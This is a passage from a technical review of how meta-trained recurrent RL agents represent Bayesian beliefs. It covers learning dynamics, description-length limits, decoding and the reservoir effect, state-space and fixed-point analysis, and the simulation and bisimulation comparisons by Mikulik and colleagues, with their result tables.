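Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned to behave well at some steps of the episode earlier in training than at others. Rabinowitz (2019) had reported a similar pattern in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*. He compared ordinary networks, each trained on a single task, with meta-trained LSTMs. In each of three kinds of task, he measured how much longer a learner took to learn a difficult part than an easy one.

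| Task | Parts compared | Ordinary network | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | a component 50 times weaker than another | 9 times as long | 1.05 times |
| Sum of five waves | highest frequency and lowest | 6.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Bandit with five situations, each with its own best action | last situation learned and first | about 400 times | 4.3 times |

The meta-trained networks learned the different parts of a task at nearly the same time, as did the ideal Bayesian learners that Rabinowitz simulated for the first two tasks.

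Meta-training, the slow learning that produced these networks, was much less even. Early in meta-training, the networks could learn only the low-frequency waves in a new task, and in the bandit, learning about one situation interfered with learning about the others. With linear functions, they first became good at learning the weaker components, the reverse of the order in ordinary networks. An agent whose meta-training ends too soon may therefore be close to optimal on some parts of a task and poor on others.

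Rabinowitz also tested the networks on unfamiliar tasks. A network trained only on the three highest frequencies did not fit lower ones at all. An ideal Bayesian with that prior would do the same, because the prior gives lower frequencies zero probability. In the linear task, however, the network increasingly underestimated components stronger than 95% of those in training. An ideal Bayesian would have estimated them accurately, because the data had very little noise. Rabinowitz suggests that such large values may push the LSTM's units to the limit of their range.

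### The same choices from different computations

Even a perfect match in behaviour would not show how a network arrives at its choices. Mikulik and colleagues trained feedforward networks that took a fixed number of recent steps as input and worked out each answer afresh, without updating a belief from one step to the next. Networks given only a short record did much worse than the LSTM. Those given the whole episode almost matched it on some tasks, including the dice, but levelled off below it on others.

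Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about another experiment, in which their agent's choices followed a pattern that neuroscientists usually take as a sign of planning with an internal model. They acknowledge that the pattern has other possible explanations.

Ideal predictions would show that a network's state is a sufficient statistic, but not whether it is minimal. Checking for minimality requires examining the state itself, which Mikulik and colleagues also did.

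### Limiting the network's description length

People don't play even simple bandits optimally. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) propose that people make the best use of limited mental resources. To test this, they trained RL² agents with a limit on *description length*, the amount of information needed to specify the network's weights.

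In their version, training produces a probability distribution q over the weights W instead of one fixed set of values. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

KL[ q(W) ‖ p(W) ] ≤ C

where p is a fixed prior over the weights and C is the limit, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Setting a weight precisely uses up more of this allowance than leaving it vague.

Binz and Schulz trained agents with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats on two-armed bandits of ten pulls, then estimated how three quantities influenced the agents' choices. The first was the difference between the arms' estimated rewards. The second was the difference in uncertainty between the arms, which matters to strategies like UCB that give uncertain arms a bonus. The third was the difference in estimated rewards divided by the total uncertainty. Thompson sampling depends on the third quantity in this task, so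 its choices become more random as total uncertainty increases.

Below 100 nats, the agents chose noisily, with a slight preference for the arm that looked better. Above that, the influence of the third quantity grew steadily. From about 1,000 nats, the agents also showed a small preference for the more uncertain arm. This analysis describes only the agents' choices, so it doesn't show that the larger networks draw samples from a belief, as Thompson sampling does.

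The researchers compared the agents with 44 people who had each played 20 of these bandits. The agents fit people's choices better than a model that combined all three influences, with a Bayesian information criterion of 5,563 against 6,159 (lower is better). They were the best model for 32 of the 44 people.

Agents with a small allowance also reproduced a mistake made by patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In the Iowa Gambling Task, two of the four arms always pay 100 points but sometimes carry large penalties, so they lose 25 points per pull on average. The other two pay only 50 but gain 25 on average. Healthy people learn to prefer the second pair, while these patients keep choosing the first. Agents with a low enough limit did so too. Binz and Schulz suggest that such agents learn the constant payment, which is easy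 to estimate, and neglect the irregular penalties. (The participants had played only one bandit, so the researchers had to invent a distribution of similar tasks for training.)

Raising the limit on description length changed the agents' exploration in some of the ways that age changes people's. In a study of 147 people aged 12 to 28, older participants were more likely to try the less familiar arm when they had several choices left than when they had only one. The number of remaining choices also affected how often people picked the arm that looked worse, but this effect did not change with age. Agents with higher limits showed both patterns, though the first was only about half as strong as in people. Training the agents on noisier rewards reduced this difference but did not eliminate it, and people still made more random choices overall. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that description length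 is only one of the limits on human thinking, which also include short-term memory and the time available for computation.

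## Reading beliefs from the hidden state: decoding and state-space analysis

Agents that store different things can make the same choices, so researchers also look inside the network. In *decoding*, they train a separate model to predict some variable from the hidden state, which tests whether the hidden state contains information about that variable. In *state-space analysis*, they track how the hidden state changes as inputs arrive. Researchers have found what look like beliefs in trained networks with both methods. Untrained networks can look surprisingly similar, though, so the interpretation of these results depends heavily on what the trained networks are compared with.

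### Beliefs about the task

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) treat meta-RL as acting in a *partially observable* environment, where the agent's observations leave out part of the situation, in this case which task it is facing. They propose that the hidden state acts as a belief about the current task.

Alver and Precup tested whether RL² agents carry a belief about the task from one attempt to the next. They compared ordinary RL² agents with a second group, whose hidden state they reset after each attempt. They gave this second group the task's identity from the second attempt on. In a two-armed bandit where one arm always gave a reward and the other never did, both kinds of agent picked an arm at random and then stayed with the rewarding arm, averaging 9.5 rewards in 10 pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both kinds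 searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second. Alver and Precup conclude that ordinary RL² agents do carry a belief about the task between attempts.

The results fit this conclusion but don't require it. A network that receives its last action and reward as inputs can play this bandit optimally with no memory, by repeating an arm that has just given a reward and switching otherwise. In the corridor, it can keep moving in its last direction and turn around only at an end with no goal. A single pull of this bandit also reveals which task it is, so the experiment can't test whether the network represents intermediate degrees of belief.

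Alver and Precup also use their proposal to explain why RL² does badly when rewards are rare. Without rewards, they argue, the agent has nothing to update its belief with. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues' running robot failed on a task with rare rewards even when they gave it the exact belief at every step.

### Measuring how much the state says about the belief

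In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured the hidden state itself in tasks that require more memory. They trained five recurrent designs, including the LSTM and a simpler gated network called the GRU, to estimate the highest expected return available after each possible action.

In the T-Maze, the agent gets a clue at the start about which way to turn at the end of a corridor 50 or 100 steps long. A harder version moves the agent in a random direction 30% of the time. In the Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In one variant, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. This is close to meta-RL, since the direction is random at the start of each episode and the agent has to work it out.

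For the mazes, the researchers calculated the exact belief with Bayes' rule. For the hikes, they approximated it with a cloud of possible positions. They then estimated the *mutual information* between the hidden state h and the belief b, which is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. It is zero if the two are independent. Formally, it is the KL divergence between the pairs (h, b) that actually occur together and pairs matched at random:

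I(h; b) = KL[ p(h, b) ‖ p(h) p(b) ]

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large network, so Lambrechts and colleagues used an estimator called MINE. It trains a second network, T, to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. Any such T gives a lower bound:

I(h; b) ≥ E_true[ T(h, b) ] − log E_shuffled[ exp T(h, b) ]

Training T raises the bound towards the true value.

The estimated information and the return both rose during training in all the tasks. The 50-step maze has 102 possible combinations of position and treasure location, so if an agent visits them equally often, its hidden state can hold at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits about them. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. The correlation between information and return was 0.82 in this maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. Some correlation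 is expected because both quantities rise with training, but the designs that learned poorly, such as the LSTM in the mazes, also ended up with less information about the belief.

The most telling experiment added randomly drifting variables that did not affect reward and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the hidden state carried more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. In the maze, this change continued long after the agent had found the best policy. But with four extra variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

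Some of the rise in information during training could come from changes in the agent's experiences rather than improvements in its memory. Trained and untrained agents have different experiences in a maze, and the more varied the experiences, the more bits the belief can contain. Lambrechts and colleagues checked this by measuring the same networks on histories from more random policies. The information still rose during training, even when every action was random, although it was lower when the actions were noisier.

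### Networks trained only to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, studied networks that take no actions and learn only to predict *value*, the expected return. They trained the networks on simulations of experiments in which a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is omitted on 10% of trials, and the mouse gets no signal indicating which trials these are.

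While waiting for a reward in Task 2, an ideal observer has to judge whether it is still coming or whether this is one of the trials without one. The probability of no reward is 10% when the odour arrives, about 20% after two seconds, and 100% after 2.8 seconds. Hennig and colleagues divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds, which gave 25 states, 14 for the time since the odour and 11 for the wait before the next odour. The ideal belief is a list of 25 probabilities, one for each state.

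They trained 12 networks of 50 GRU units on each task, then fitted a linear decoder:

estimated belief = W × hidden state

where W is the matrix that gives the smallest squared error. They measured its accuracy on new trials by R², the share of the belief's variance that the decoder accounts for.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

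The networks had learned to output one number, the value, yet their activity encoded much of a 25-number belief. A second decoder, which predicted the task's true state from that activity, did nearly as well as the ideal belief.

Hennig and colleagues could decode the belief much less accurately from networks with only two units than from larger ones. The two-unit networks still predicted value well, and the larger networks did no better. A small network that learns from reward may therefore keep only part of the belief, while a larger one may keep more than it needs to predict value.

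Wang and Kurth-Nelson decoded an ideal observer's estimate of volatility from the hidden state of an agent that does act. Their bandit task alternated between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the better arm kept changing. They fitted a regression to predict the estimate from the hidden state, then applied it to new episodes. They also found that about 37% of individual units tracked the true volatility.

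### The reservoir effect

In Hennig and colleagues' table, the decoding scores for untrained networks are well above zero. An untrained network's weights are random and unrelated to the task, so it can't be computing a belief. A decoder can still recover one because a recurrent network mixes each new input with what remains of earlier ones. Its state is therefore a kind of trace of its past inputs, and the belief is a function of those inputs.

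A made-up network with a single unit makes this concrete. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the update be

sₜ = sₜ₋₁/3 + xₜ

starting from zero. After three tosses there are eight possible states:

| Tosses | State | Heads so far |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1/9 | 1 |
| THT | 1/3 | 1 |
| HHT | 4/9 | 2 |
| TTH | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 10/9 | 2 |
| THH | 4/3 | 2 |
| HHH | 13/9 | 3 |

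Every sequence has its own state, so a decoder that can learn an arbitrary table will recover the number of heads without error, and the mutual information between the state and the count is as high as it can be. But the unit gives HTT, THT and TTH three different states, although an ideal predictor treats them alike, so the decoder, not the unit, groups them by count.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this happened in their bandit agents, and call it a *reservoir effect*. (In reservoir computing, engineers leave a recurrent network at its random starting weights and train only a readout.) They fitted decoders to their trained agents and to untrained copies. The decoders had three hidden layers and received only a few summary numbers for each hidden state. On the bandits, the decoding error was often about the same for trained and untrained agents.

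In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) also decoded the ideal belief with low error from an untrained recurrent layer of 256 units, using a bandit task of 40 pulls. They conclude that decoding alone can't show that two representations are equivalent.

The effect should be strongest in short tasks, since old inputs fade. In the one-unit network, the weight of each toss falls to a third of its previous value at every step. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the first toss is lost after about 15 steps. An untrained network that forgot this quickly would have no trace of the clue by the end of a 50-step maze, so training would have to create a lasting memory, but it would have far less to add in a bandit of 20 pulls.

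### Which controls answer the objection

The minimum control is to fit the same decoder to an untrained network, which measures how much of the accuracy is possible without training. The bandit results show that this can be nearly all of it. Even a clear improvement over the untrained network is open to doubt, because random weights chosen another way might narrow the gap. Hennig and colleagues chose them differently, using a gain setting that controls how long the network's response to an input lasts. At a suitable gain, a linear decoder could read the belief from the random networks, and value predictions based on these networks were nearly as good as those of fully trained ones.

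A linear decoder is a stricter test than a flexible one because it can't learn an arbitrary mapping from hidden states to the quantity being decoded. In the one-unit network, the best straight-line fit accounts for 62% of the variance in the number of heads after three tosses, but only 10% after twenty. The test is less strict in large networks, because a weighted sum of many random units whose activity fades at different rates can approximate almost any function of the recent past. Hennig and colleagues found that decoding from untrained networks improved as they added units.

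The reservoir effect less easily explains Lambrechts and colleagues' results on irrelevant variables. Random weights do not favour inputs that matter for reward, so a simple trace of past inputs would keep relevant and irrelevant variables alike. The trained networks kept more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones, so training had changed what they retained.

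Hennig and colleagues also gave each network either an odour or a reward, then no further input, and counted the steps until its activity returned to its resting state. The ideal belief takes longer to settle after an odour, because the reward can come up to 14 steps later, whereas the wait after a reward has a minimum of only 10 steps. Every trained network also took longer after an odour. The random networks with the best gain took around 200 steps in both cases, compared with 15 for the ideal belief after an odour in Task 2. Of all the measures they tried, this one separated trained from untrained networks most reliably, and it did so at every network size. However, it is a coarse measure, and a network could pass it without updating its belief correctly at each step.

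One can also decode in reverse, predicting the hidden state from the belief. This can't work for the one-unit network, because one head in three tosses corresponds to three different hidden states. Mikulik and colleagues include this reverse mapping in their *simulation* method, which compares whole state machines.

Whatever the baseline, a decoder can find information that the network never uses. To show that a decoded belief affects the agent's choices, researchers have to alter that belief in the hidden state and observe whether the choices change.

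### Following the state as it moves

Decoding an agent's belief at each moment does not show how one belief leads to the next. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) assumes that recurrent agents can store their history and examines how they organise successive decisions into a long-term strategy. Answering questions like this requires tracking how the hidden state changes over time.

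A hidden state of 64 numbers is a point in a space of 64 dimensions, and an episode is a path through that space, called a *trajectory*. To draw it on paper, researchers usually use *principal component analysis* (PCA). This method finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. In symbols, the directions are the vectors u that satisfy

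C u = λ u

where C is the covariance matrix of the recorded states and λ is the variance along u. If m is the average state, the two coordinates of a state s in the picture are (s − m)·u₁ and (s − m)·u₂. The picture accounts for a share (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ of the total variance.

Ortega and colleagues' plot of their coin-tossing network's hidden states resembled the lattice of counts. After ten tosses the lattice has only 11 endpoints, whereas a network that merely kept a trace of its inputs would have up to 1,024, one for each sequence. The plot is therefore evidence about how the network updates its state as well as what the state contains, provided that the states really coincide and don't just overlap in the plot.

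Wang and Kurth-Nelson plotted the hidden states of an agent trained on correlated bandits, whose two reward probabilities add up to 1. The plots show trajectories during individual episodes and states after 100 pulls of bandits with a range of reward probabilities. The ideal belief for this task depends only on how many outcomes favored each arm, so two dimensions are enough to represent it. But by the hundredth pull a good agent nearly always chooses the better arm, so states that differ in what the agent has learned also differ in what it has just done, and a plot can't easily separate the two.

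A second plot in the same paper shows how the agent's hidden state responds when the task changes without warning. On each trial, a target appears on the left or the right. Looking at the target brings a reward on only one side, and the rewarded side switches from time to time. At the start of a trial, before the target appeared, the hidden states formed two clusters, one for each side that could be rewarded. After a single trial with an unexpected outcome, the state jumped from one cluster to the other. The plot shows one trained network over 1,200 episodes, and other copies of the network gave very similar results.

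An ideal observer's belief would jump too, because the rewards in this task are reliable enough for one surprising outcome to reveal a reversal. The jump also means that the agent learns about both targets from an outcome on one. But an on–off switch would produce the same two clusters. Telling the two explanations apart would require unreliable rewards, because a single surprise should then move a state that encodes a belief only part of the way between the clusters.

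### Fixed points and line attractors

A picture gives an impression of where the state tends to settle. Researchers can make this precise by looking for *fixed points*, which are states that do not change when the input stays the same. With the update function g from the recurrent network's equations and a constant input x, a fixed point s* satisfies

s* = g(x, s*)

A computer can find a fixed point by starting from many different states and adjusting each to make the difference between s and g(x, s) as small as possible. Near a fixed point, a small displacement δ becomes approximately Jδ after one step, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to the state. If all the eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the displacement shrinks toward zero and the fixed point is stable.

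For the mouse tasks, the natural choice is to give the network no input. Once the minimum wait is over, an ideal observer waiting for the next odour learns nothing new from the absence of input, so its belief stays constant at a fixed point. Hennig and colleagues found a matching fixed point in their trained networks. An odour pushed the activity away from this point and along a path that lasted until a reward arrived or the time for one had passed.

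Every network trained on Task 1 took longer to return than every network trained on Task 2, consistent with the beliefs that each task requires. In Task 2, an observer who has waited 2.8 seconds knows that no reward is coming and should go back to waiting for an odour. This situation never arises in Task 1, so training does not constrain how the network responds to it. Two of the Task 1 networks never returned, because they had a second fixed point that corresponded to waiting for a reward.

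A network can remember a quantity that can take any value by using a *line attractor*, a continuous row of fixed points, where isolated fixed points would not be enough. The state stays wherever it is along the row and returns to the row if pushed off it. J has one eigenvalue of 1, for movement along the line, and its other eigenvalues are smaller. Line attractors are well suited to adding up evidence. In a correlated bandit, for example, each vote for the left arm could move the state one step along the line and each vote for the right arm could move it one step back. An LSTM's memory cell has this property almost by design. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in networks trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Mikulik and colleagues cite this work among careful studies of internal dynamics.

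A trained network only needs to retain information for the length of an episode. If the eigenvalue along the line is 0.99 instead of 1, the network takes about 69 steps to lose half of what it has stored, which hardly matters in a bandit task of 20 pulls. If the eigenvalue is 0.95, it loses half in about 14 steps, before the episode ends.

Hennig and colleagues found such a case in another mouse task, where rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials and the network had to infer the current block from the rewards. Between trials, its activity rested in one of two places, depending on the block. These looked like two fixed points, as the ideal belief would have. But when the researchers left the network without input for long enough, the activity drifted from both places to a single one. The two places remained separate for all the waiting times that occurred in training, so the drift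 did not hurt the network's performance there.

Bandits are awkward for this kind of analysis because every step gives the network an action and an outcome as input. The researcher therefore has to pick an input to hold constant, such as "left, reward". The fixed points then describe how the network responds when that input repeats indefinitely, which may have little to do with how it handles ordinary play.

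### Extracting a finite-state machine

If the hidden states fall into separate groups, researchers can replace the network with a table. They run the agent, group its hidden states, and record the agent's action in each group and which group follows after each input. They then merge any groups that lead to the same outputs now and after every possible sequence of later inputs. The result is a *finite-state machine* that a person may be able to read. Koul, Greydanus and Fern did this in 2018 for agents that play Atari games, and Mikulik and colleagues describe their aim as producing machines small enough for people to interpret.

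For an agent that has learned to predict coin tosses perfectly, extraction could in principle recover the exact lattice of heads and tails counts, which has 231 states for sequences of up to 20 tosses.

The method would recover the same machine from an agent that stores the full list of tosses and calculates each prediction from it, because the merging step removes any distinction that doesn't affect behaviour. The final machine is a good summary of what an agent does, but the number of groups before merging is better evidence of how the agent stores what it has learned.

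### The limits of two-dimensional pictures

Hidden-state activity that varies mostly along a few dimensions is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Mikulik and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in their agents' hidden states lay along the first two to four principal components, choosing the number according to the size of the ideal belief. The share was between 93% and 98% before training and between 88% and 97% afterward, and on most of the tasks it was higher before training.

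PCA also ranks directions by how much the state varies along them, which may not reflect how much they matter to the agent. In the T-Maze, specifying the treasure's location takes one bit, while specifying the agent's position takes more than five. A network could store the clue in a direction with very little variance, and a plot of the first two components would not show it, even though the whole return depends on it. The two components that Hennig and colleagues plotted together accounted for 83% and 79% of the variance in the odour tasks, and 68% in the task with blocks.

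Two points that overlap in the plot may also be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. This matters most when testing whether HT and TH lead to the same state, because the belief hypothesis predicts that the two points will overlap. Looking at the plot can't settle the question, but the distance between the two states in the full space is easy to measure.

In some tasks, two dimensions are too few to show even the ideal agent's full belief. In an ordinary two-armed bandit, for example, the belief consists of four counts. Mikulik et al. and Kuo et al. both colour the points in their bandit plots by the probability of choosing each arm, and the smooth bands of colour make the trained and ideal agents look alike. But because the colours show only choice probabilities, two states with the same colour can represent different amounts of evidence, as (0, 0) and (1, 1) do in the coin lattice.

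## Comparing agents as state machines: simulation and bisimulation

If an agent works by updating a belief, its hidden state should change as an ideal observer's belief would, and lead to the same outputs. Computer scientists compare programs in a similar way. *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995) describes methods for matching the states of two systems, treating one as the specification and the other as its implementation. Mikulik and colleagues adapted this idea to compare trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents.

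### States, traces and simulations

A *state machine* has a set of states, a starting state s₀, an update function g and an output function f. Given an input x and the current state s, the next state is g(x, s) and the output is f(x, s). A recurrent network with frozen weights is a state machine whose state is its hidden state. The lattice of coin counts is also a state machine, whose state is a pair (heads, tails) and whose output is the probability of heads on the next toss.

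A *trace* is the record of one run:

s₀ x₁ s₁ x₂ s₂ … x_T s_T

The machines in this comparison are deterministic, so the inputs determine the whole trace. This holds even for a bandit player that picks arms at random, because its output is the probability of picking each arm, and the arm it picks becomes part of the next input.

Machine M *simulates* machine N if some function φ from N's states to M's states turns every trace of N into a trace of M with the same outputs. For every state s that N can reach and every input x, this requires

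φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s))

f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

and φ must also send N's starting state to M's. According to the first equation, updating the state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines *computationally equivalent* if each simulates the other, which takes two functions, one in each direction.

### Eight histories and four counts

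Two machines predict the tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. The history machine stores every toss in order, and the count machine stores only the numbers of heads and tails. Both give the ideal probability that the next toss is heads, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which the history machine calculates from its list each time. After three tosses, the history machine can be in eight states and the count machine in four.

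| Count machine (heads, tails) | History machine | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | HHH | 4/5 |
| (2, 1) | HHT, HTH or THH | 3/5 |
| (1, 2) | HTT, THT or TTH | 2/5 |
| (0, 3) | TTT | 1/5 |

The function that maps each history to its counts satisfies both equations. For example, it maps HT to (1, 1). If the next toss is heads, the history machine moves to HTH and the count machine moves to (2, 1), which are the counts for HTH. The two machines' predictions agree at every step, so the count machine simulates the history machine.

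No function ψ can do the same in the other direction, from the count machine to the history machine. A head followed by a tail takes the count machine to (1, 1) and the history machine to HT, so ψ(1, 1) would have to be HT. But a tail followed by a head also takes the count machine to (1, 1), while the history machine ends up at TH, so ψ(1, 1) would have to be TH as well. After three tosses, ψ(2, 1) would have to equal HHT, HTH and THH at once.

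Lynch and Vaandrager call a function like φ a *refinement*. They also define a looser match, the *forward simulation*, in which one state may have several images. There is a forward simulation from counts to histories, but no refinement.

### Bisimulation

A *bisimulation* is a relation R, that is, a set of pairs (s, t) with s from one machine and t from the other. It has to include the pair of starting states, and for every pair (s, t) in R and every input x,

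f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, t)

(g_N(x, s), g_M(x, t)) is also in R

A state can appear in several pairs. If R pairs each history with its counts, (1, 1) appears with both HT and TH, and all the conditions hold. The history machine and the count machine are therefore bisimilar, although the history machine has far more states.

Two deterministic machines that accept any input at any time are bisimilar exactly when they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. If their outputs always agree, one can build R by pairing the two states that each input sequence leads to. Bisimulation therefore can't distinguish an agent that updates a compact belief from one that keeps a full list and calculates the belief when needed.

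Simulation in both directions is a stricter test than simulation in one. If φ and ψ both exist, φ maps the state that N reaches after any history to the state that M reaches after the same history, and ψ maps it back. The two machines then have the same reachable states under different names. If the machines behave identically but ψ doesn't exist, they differ in what they store. N has *surplus memory*, meaning that it reaches different states after some histories that lead M to the same state.

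If a network is an ideal predictor, so that its predictions match the count machine's after every sequence of tosses, then the function φ from network states to counts must exist. When two histories lead the network to the same state, its later predictions are the same for both. The histories must then have the same counts, because different counts eventually lead to different predictions. Each network state therefore belongs to exactly one pair of counts, which φ assigns to it. This holds however the network arrives at its predictions, so testing whether it updates a compact belief requires the map in the other direction, from counts to network states.

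In bandit tasks, good play doesn't always require the full belief, so a network could play perfectly while merging counts that the ideal agent keeps separate. The map from the network to the ideal agent could then fail too.

### From equations to measurements

A trained network won't satisfy these equations exactly, and nobody can check every trace. Mikulik and colleagues therefore measured how nearly the equations hold on a sample of episodes:

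1. Give both agents identical inputs. In a prediction task, both receive the same observations. In a bandit, the trained network plays, and the ideal agent receives the same actions and rewards and updates its counts accordingly.
2. Record both agents' states at every step. For an LSTM, the state includes the contents of the memory cells.
3. Reduce the network's state to its first n principal components, where n is the number of values in the ideal belief (between two and four). Then *whiten* these components, which means rescaling each to have a variance of 1. The ideal agent's state also goes through this step, but it has only n dimensions to begin with, so it loses nothing.
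4. Train a feedforward network to predict one agent's reduced state from the other's, using 500 episodes. Train another for the opposite direction.
5. On 500 new episodes, calculate the mean squared error of the predicted states. This is the *state dissimilarity*, Dₛ.
6. Implant the predicted state in the other agent, compute the output that follows, and compare it with the original agent's output. The difference is the *output dissimilarity*, Dₒ. For predictions it is a KL divergence, and for bandits an absolute difference in reward.

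In the notation of principal component analysis, with average state m, directions uᵢ and variances λᵢ, the third step turns a state s into the n numbers

zᵢ = (s − m)·uᵢ / √λᵢ

Implanting a state in the ideal agent is easy, since n numbers specify it completely. The trained network needs 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues set the first n components from the map and gave all the others their average values:

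s′ = m + √λ₁ φ₁ u₁ + … + √λₙ φₙ uₙ

Whitening makes the state dissimilarity roughly equal to the share of variance that the map fails to explain. The dissimilarity is about 1 for a map that always outputs the average state and 0 for a perfect map.

The one-unit network with the update sₜ = sₜ₋₁/3 + xₜ remembers more than the counts. After three tosses it has eight possible states, one for each sequence, and a flexible map can still turn these into counts without error. No map from counts to states can be exact, because sequences with the same count can have different states. The map with the smallest squared error sends each count to the average of its states, and its state dissimilarity is 0.38.

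Those averages can also lead to wrong outputs. The three histories with one head have the states 1/9, 1/3 and 1, which average 0.48. The network is never in this state, and the nearest state it visits is 4/9, which belongs to HHT. A readout that treats 0.48 like 4/9 would predict heads with probability 3/5 instead of 2/5. Such a network could predict perfectly when it runs normally and still predict badly from implanted states.

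### A bound at every step, or an average

Approximate bisimulation, from control theory, offers a stronger guarantee than these averages. Girard and Pappas (2005), in *Approximate Bisimulations for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, allow the outputs of paired states to differ by up to a fixed amount δ, but still require that paired states move to paired states. If the starting states are paired, the outputs of the two systems stay within δ of each other at every step of every run. With δ = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

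To prove such a bound, Girard and Pappas look for a function V of the two systems' states that is never smaller than the difference between their outputs and never increases as the systems move. If V starts at or below δ, the outputs never differ by more than δ. In one example, they replaced a nonlinear system of three variables with linear ones, and proved a bound of 0.679 for a linear system with three variables and 0.590 for one with two. Each bound holds for every starting point in a region, and the proofs required no simulated runs. However, their method of computing V requires systems with polynomial equations, and an LSTM's equations aren't polynomials.

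Mikulik and colleagues' measures are averages over sampled episodes, so they can hide rare failures. If one episode in 500 has a mismatch of 5 nats and the rest have none, the average is only 0.01 nats. The researchers also implant a new state at each step instead of letting the second agent run on from a single implant, so their measurements wouldn't reveal errors that grow from step to step. An error that doubled at every step would go from 0.001 to about 1 after ten steps.

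### Fourteen tasks, two directions

The table shows Mikulik and colleagues' median results over ten networks per task, before and after training. "Network to ideal" means that the network's state is mapped to a state of the ideal agent, which then produces the output.

| Task | Dₛ, network to ideal | Dₒ, network to ideal | Dₛ, ideal to network | Dₒ, ideal to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
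| Coin, strong biases common | 0.350 → 0.025 | 0.356 → 0.0008 | 0.153 → 0.014 | 0.242 → 0.088 |
| Coin, heads usually rare | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Die, uniform prior | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
| Die, strong biases common | 0.052 → 0.012 | 0.411 → 0.001 | 0.051 → 0.003 | 0.325 → 0.024 |
| Die, one side usually rare | 0.050 → 0.010 | 0.797 → 0.001 | 0.064 → 0.005 | 0.438 → 0.024 |
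| Normal values, more noise | 0.356 → 0.116 | 0.375 → 0.010 | 0.073 → 0.040 | 0.461 → 0.111 |
| Normal values, less noise | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Exponential values, broad prior | 0.415 → 0.193 | 120,000 → 0.842 | 0.061 → 0.016 | 10.8 → 0.412 |
| Exponential values, narrower prior | 0.185 → 0.028 | 13 million → 0.002 | 0.217 → 0.021 | 13.0 → 0.601 |
| Bandit, both arms uniform | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
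| Bandit, one arm usually better | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
| Bandit, normal rewards, wide prior | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |
| Bandit, normal rewards, narrow prior | 0.119 → 0.099 | 0.085 → 0.003 | 0.181 → 0.059 | 0.060 → 0.068 |

The match from network to ideal agent is very good. Training reduced the output dissimilarity by more than 95% on all 14 tasks. The largest remaining dissimilarity, 0.842, is for exponentially distributed observations with a broad prior. That prior allows rates so close to zero that the observations have no finite average, and a few enormous observations can dominate the measured error.

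On the bandits, though, this output measure adds almost nothing to the comparison of behaviour. Before training, the networks' rewards fell short of the ideal agent's by 0.109, 0.151, 0.415 and 0.083 on the four bandits, nearly the same as the output dissimilarities of 0.114, 0.150, 0.419 and 0.085. This is expected if the map recovers the right counts, because the ideal agent then plays from the implanted counts just as it would from its own.

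The results are mixed in the direction from ideal agent to network. Training lowered the output dissimilarity on every prediction task, but what remained ranged from about 4% of the untrained value (exponential values, broad prior) to 58% (normal values, less noise). The match was good for dice but weaker for coins, with more than half the untrained value remaining for coins on which heads were usually rare.

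On the bandits, training did not help in this direction. Three of the four output dissimilarities were higher after training, some only slightly, and the fourth barely changed. The bandit values appear to be rewards per pull. In 20 pulls of the uniform bandit, random play earns 10 rewards and good play about 12, a difference of about 0.1 per pull. The trained network lost 0.104 per pull when it acted from implanted states, so it did about as badly as an untrained network acting from its own states. With normal rewards and a wide prior, it lost 0.430, slightly more than the untrained network's 0.415.

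Memory matters least in the one bandit with a low value. Its first arm succeeds two-thirds of the time on average and its second arm one-third, so a player can do well by always choosing the first. In the same bandit, untrained networks acting from implanted states came within 0.005 of the ideal reward. This is hard to explain, because there is no reason a belief should help a network that has never learned to use one.

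### Is surplus memory to blame?
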